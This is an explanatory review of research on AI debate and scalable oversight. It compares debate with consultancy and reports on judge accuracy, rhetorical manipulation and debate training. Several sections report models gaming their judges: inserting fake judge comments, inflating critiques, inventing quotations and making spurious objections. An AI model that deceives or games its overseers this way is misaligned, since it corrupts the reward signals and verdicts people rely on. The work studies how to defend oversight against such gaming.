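Hiding a story from the judge is an artificial handicap, because a system much more capable than its supervisor would mainly be better at reasoning. The supervisor might have all the relevant facts and still not know what follows from them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore used nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, only three of which had a text hidden from the judge. The other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and questions about images, gave the judge and the debaters the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

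Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks. When a text was hidden from them, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, also did better with debate than when answering directly, though judges did better still when given the text. When no text was hidden, the advantage over direct answering mostly disappeared. On the text-only tasks of this kind, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse with debate when it judged copies of itself, but this is little evidence about weak supervisors because the judge was as capable as the debaters.

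The effect of persuasiveness was also smaller. Stronger debaters still led to more accurate verdicts, but only slightly, and choosing the best of four arguments made no clear difference. Khan and colleagues may therefore have found a larger effect partly because their judges could not read the stories they were asked about and had to rely entirely on the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suggested that their own results may also be weak because developers train models to answer questions directly, not to judge debates.

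People may use debates better than those models did. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated specialised science and technology topics, with no hidden text, before non-expert human judges. The judges answered before and after the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. Debate had inconsistent effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Debate can therefore help people even when there is no hidden text, but 57.6% is still a poor score on questions with two options.

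### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a weak baseline. A consultant with an assigned answer argues for a falsehood half the time, so a judge who always believes it is right half the time. Few real advisers are wrong that often. When Gemini 1.5 Pro could choose its own answer, it chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions and 84% of the other text-only ones. A judge who always believed it would have been right just as often.

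Debate loses much of its lead over consultancy in the fairer test, which gives the speakers open roles. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for its own answer to the question. In Kenton and colleagues' version of open debate, one debater does the same and the other has to oppose it. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on the hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

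However, the averages don't show how the judge's errors differed between open consultancy and open debate. In open consultancy, the judge mostly agreed with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge was somewhat less likely to accept a right answer but much more likely to reject a wrong one. The second effect probably matters more for training, because a judge who accepts whatever answer the system gives will reinforce its mistakes.

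There is also a case for keeping consultants that are assigned the false answer. Current models mostly choose the true answer because their developers have trained them to be honest, and debate is meant to work even if that training has failed. A dishonest consultant would argue for the false answer whenever it expected the judge to believe it. Assigned roles are unrealistic for today's models, but they test how well judges do against a consultant arguing for the false answer, which open roles rarely do. It seems best to report results for assigned roles, open roles and direct answering.

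### When a critic helps

The most informative recent work uses open roles and lets the judge see everything, and its first results went against debate. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. In one version, two debaters each wrote a solution and then argued about them. When both of GPT-5 mini's programs were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after two separate consultancies. The researchers argued that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Showing the judge the solutions without any arguments worked at least as well as debate in nearly every condition.

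In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested stronger models in a format that avoids this problem. A proposer writes one solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it and explains why, and the two then exchange rebuttals. The judge decides only whether the solution is correct. The study compares this format with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution unopposed.

Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Accuracy alone can overrate a judge who accepts every solution. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, that judge is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378. Debate raised macro-F1 by about 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and had no significant effect for the other two. The gain came mainly from judges accepting fewer incorrect solutions.

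*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics, for a total of eight combinations of task and models. In this table, "answer only" means that the judge saw the proposed solution without any argument for or against it.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic, no rebuttals | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
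| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

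Debate significantly beat consultancy in five of the eight. A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because judges agree with the proposer less often in debates. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures, which show smaller but still significant gains in the same five, of between 2.5 and 10.9 points. The choice of baseline matters again. In mathematics, gpt-oss judged better with debate than with consultancy only because the consultant made its judgments worse. It did just as well with the solution alone as with debate.

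Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped under two conditions. The critic has to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution. The judge also has to check the critic's claims, for instance by running through a proposed counterexample, instead of summarising them as testimony. In the three successful pairings of the May study, judges worked through the problem themselves in 91–100% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. For gpt-oss, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate.

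The researchers describe this as a hypothesis that fits five pairings. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so it is unclear whether either alone would be enough. In their June analysis of code, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, and the researchers concluded that judges were "likely just rubber stamping" the critic. This is harmless while the critic is honest and usually right, but would be a serious weakness if the critic had a reason to mislead.

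In the successful pairings of the May study, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges decided the same way with and without them at least 94% of the time, so a single independent critique worked about as well with less computation. Kenton and colleagues found no significant benefit from three turns over one, and Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds. These results are a problem for a proposal that relies on debaters answering each other. One possible reason for them is that none of these protocols forces the debaters to narrow their dispute to a single claim, as the prime-counting game does, so later turns may have had little to add.

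### Reluctant liars and untrained debaters

In all the experiments with model debaters, the debaters assigned to lie are not very good at it. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to have people with no programming experience judge debates about what a piece of code would output. The team dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Inept lying makes both debate and consultancy look safer than they are, so it doesn't clearly favour either. The best evidence about skilled liars still comes from Michael and colleagues' experiment with student debaters, in which debate kept its advantage over consultancy.

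These designs also measure the judge, whereas debate is a method for training the debaters. A more accurate judge should give better training rewards, but training also pushes debaters to find that judge's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated this pressure in 2026 by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that a weaker judge preferred. Without a critic, stronger selection on one set of programming problems made the chosen solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Adding a critic largely fixed this. Selecting the best critiques as well made no measurable difference. A round of rebuttals improved results on programming and logic puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs.

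The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and choosing among ready-made solutions is a limited substitute for training. A debater trained on thousands of questions could discover a trick that works on its judge every time, and experiments that select among answers to one question at a time cannot show whether this would happen.

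## Experiments with biased rhetoric, prior beliefs and debaters trained to win

Even a simple trick can work on every judge. People often give too much weight to what they hear first, and they can mistake length or technical vocabulary for substance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such habits still sway verdicts when someone argues the other side.

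### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

The researchers took four detective stories with known solutions and had two language models argue about each, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the stories. Each debater spoke three times, to set out the facts, make the accusation and answer the opponent. The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques: anchoring (exploiting the judge's tendency to give more weight to what they read first), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. Half of the rewrites favored the correct side and half the incorrect side. Including the four originals, there were 68 debates.

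Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to turn an even split among judges into about 59 to 41. The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, because only 80 judges were planned for each.

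Only about 30% of judges could say which side had used a biased rhetorical technique, and 11% could name the technique. Judges who correctly identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But they answered this question after giving their verdict, so some may have labelled the side they had already rejected as biased.

Liu and colleagues tested the debates on six model judges before showing them to people. They kept a rewrite only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from rhetoric that had already worked on at least one model judge. This selection is a reasonable stand-in for training a debater, which would also keep what works, but it probably makes the result overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric.

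A more serious limitation is that the other side's speeches were unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent never answered the rewritten argument. It could not point out a false dilemma, for instance, although debate is supposed to protect the judge through such replies. The experiment shows that rhetoric can still sway people who read an opposing case, but it did not test how much an opponent that responds to the rhetoric would help.

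The experiment also has no consultancy condition, in which a single adviser argues unopposed. Such an adviser, using the same jargon, might have moved judges by five points or by 25, so the result doesn't show whether manipulation is weaker or stronger in debate than in consultancy.

Judges' accuracy varied more with speaking order than with any of the techniques. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, and there were only four stories, so the two in which that debater spoke first may just have been easier. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that verified quotes helped judges more than arguments did, although people who focus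 on physical evidence may also be better at detective stories.

### Judges who start out wrong

A dishonest debater needs fewer tricks when the judge already believes the falsehood. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to misjudge a claim about US policy on them in the 1970s. Across all conditions, 507 people gave judgments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not rise after a consultancy.

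A judge who is right 57.6% of the time would reward the false answer in about 42 of every 100 debates. Judges' confidence only partly indicated which verdicts were correct. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, about a quarter of verdicts were given with at least 85% confidence, and a quarter of those were wrong. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text experiment, a similar confidence filter kept most of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of them.

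Combining several people's verdicts helped more. A simple vote rose from 43.1% accuracy before the debate to 62.5% after it, and a vote weighted by each judge's confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers calculated these votes afterwards from individual answers. When groups discussed the debate before deciding, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). The results give some support to the theoretical case for juries, although even the confidence-weighted vote was wrong about a third of the time.

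Model judges reacted less predictably. The researchers instructed them to hold true or false general beliefs. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate and rose from 11% to 21% after a consultancy. Copies with a true belief improved slightly after a debate and dropped from 92% to 75% after a consultancy. Debate seems to have reinforced whatever belief the model started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and accuracy among its copies with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These implanted beliefs imitate human stubbornness imperfectly, because a model that keeps its belief may just be following instructions. That can't explain the result for the small open model Gemma-3-4B, which had no implanted belief and fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

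In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease, with GPT-4o arguing from reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, but the sceptics also gained five from consultancy, so debate's advantage for them was not significant.

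Debate helped the mainstream judges mainly by making it harder for an adviser to talk them out of true beliefs. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Firmly held errors were harder to correct. Among judges who began confident and wrong, 33.3% changed to the right answer after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

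### What training finds when nobody objects

The debaters in these experiments gained nothing from winning, whereas reinforcement learning rewards debaters for it. If one solution in a thousand happens to contain a phrase that leads the judge to accept a wrong answer, that solution will earn a high reward and training will make the phrase more common, even if the model never intended to deceive anyone. A judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate afterwards, which makes training the decisive test of debate. In the post that accompanied *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it.

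Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how judges are fooled when the model has no opponent. Wang trained two small models on grade-school mathematics and rewarded them whenever a judge accepted their solution. The judges were other language models, which saw the solution but not the right answer and did not change during training. One judge accepted 57% of the smaller model's answers to a set of test problems before the model was trained and 91% afterwards, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the worst judge, only 2% of the model's answers were correct by the end of training, and the judge accepted all of them.

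The wrong answers that judges accepted often contained ordinary errors. In one, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model gets each number right but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest of the main judges accepts the solution. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, describes a similar failure in models that train on their own verdicts. It occurs because a model's verdict on an answer it has just seen does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct.

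The Google DeepMind researchers write that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the model in training). Wang's results complicate this, because nearly all of the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, and the models exploited them anyway. The judge's own skill may matter more than its lead over the model. Hacking reached a set level after about 26 training steps with a 3-billion-parameter judge about six times the size of its model, but took about 90 steps with a 7-billion-parameter judge about five times the size of its model. Wang had only 12 pairings of model and judge, too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of its lead.

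### Adding a critic to the training

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model to win hidden-text debates in which debaters had to defend assigned answers. They found that the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, while training lone consultants did not produce a similar gain. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported a larger test in August 2026. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is a version of RLHF in which a model supplies the verdicts.

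The researchers trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge, which they left unchanged, was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
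4. The proposer's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic receives the rest.

A single model played both parts. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run where those answers determined the reward.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the truth for much longer, and accuracy levelled off at its peak instead of falling.

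| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge without a critic | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Training on true answers beat training on the unaided judge by 4.67 points. The critic recovered 2.11 of those points, or 45%.

The two-point gain is small. The researchers care more that accuracy stayed near its peak, and rightly, because developers without the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, so some of the delay in judge hacking may come from slower training.

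Two other ways of helping the judge did not work. When the researchers showed it two solutions and asked for the better one, hacking happened faster because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Competition between two answers was evidently not enough without an argument about what was wrong with one of them. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

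In another experiment, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. They call this a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal a model acquired in earlier training.

### Critics that fool the judge

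The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Length also had the largest estimated effect of any technique on Liu and colleagues' human judges, but here no one had told the model to use it. The researchers had to cap critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

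Even the restricted critic was not honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely later. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and announced in bold capitals that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The 150-word cap also has a drawback, since a subtle error may take longer to explain.

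The researchers argue that a dishonest critic can be acceptable, because after training the developers keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the best case whether or not the client is guilty. This works as long as false criticism succeeds less often than true criticism. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but the proposer still does better by being right. If the critic wins every time, correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the proposer can't learn from it.

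That may be why Wells and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy rise in a similar experiment even as judge hacking got worse. Their critic learned to win with spurious objections. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one important difference is that their starting model could already solve most problems in an easier mathematics dataset and judge most of the solutions. The Google DeepMind researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words), which artificially weakened it. A critic in that position may have little left to gain from finding real errors and more from exaggeration.

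The order of play may also contribute. The Google DeepMind researchers note in their post that the critic can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to anticipate every possible objection. But their own experiment used this order, so it can't explain the difference between the two results. The experiments also used different models, data and training methods, and no one has varied these one at a time. The difference is partly one of degree, since critics in both experiments learned to bluff.

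### Rebuttals, fixed critics and stubborn judges

Rebuttals seldom changed verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiments with untrained debaters. In the Google DeepMind experiments, they brought no advantage with the normal judge but mattered more when the judge was very weak. To weaken the judge, the researchers switched off its hidden reasoning and held its responses to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then began inventing quotations from the proposer's solution, and the judge accepted them as genuine. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge without a rebuttal. The proposer also resorted to capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to looking at the mathematics.

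Results conflict on whether the critic needs training at all. An ordinary prompted critic was enough in Arcadia Alignment's selection experiment, but in the Google DeepMind team's preliminary training runs, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer were no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. In Arcadia's experiment, extra computation did not fully explain the benefit of debate on programming problems and logic puzzles, because the benefit remained after the researchers gave the proposer a matching amount of additional reasoning. On formal proofs, the additional reasoning worked better than debate.

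A likely reason is that a fixed critic, like a fixed judge, has fixed blind spots. A proposer can find them over the course of training, but can hardly find them through selection on one problem at a time. Tricks that work on one problem also seem to carry over easily to others. When the Google DeepMind researchers trained on a fifth of their data, learning to convince the judge transferred to new problems better than learning to solve the problems did, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are the same across problems.

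Finally, the researchers tested whether the critic could do better with every incentive to be honest. They kept the proposer fixed and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or too hard to shift once it had formed an initial view. In either case, a critic can correctly identify a solution as wrong and still fail to convince a weaker judge, even in mathematics, where errors can be checked. The researchers expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to tell from sound reasoning in tasks that involve value judgements or have no agreed answer, but they have not yet tested debate training on such tasks.
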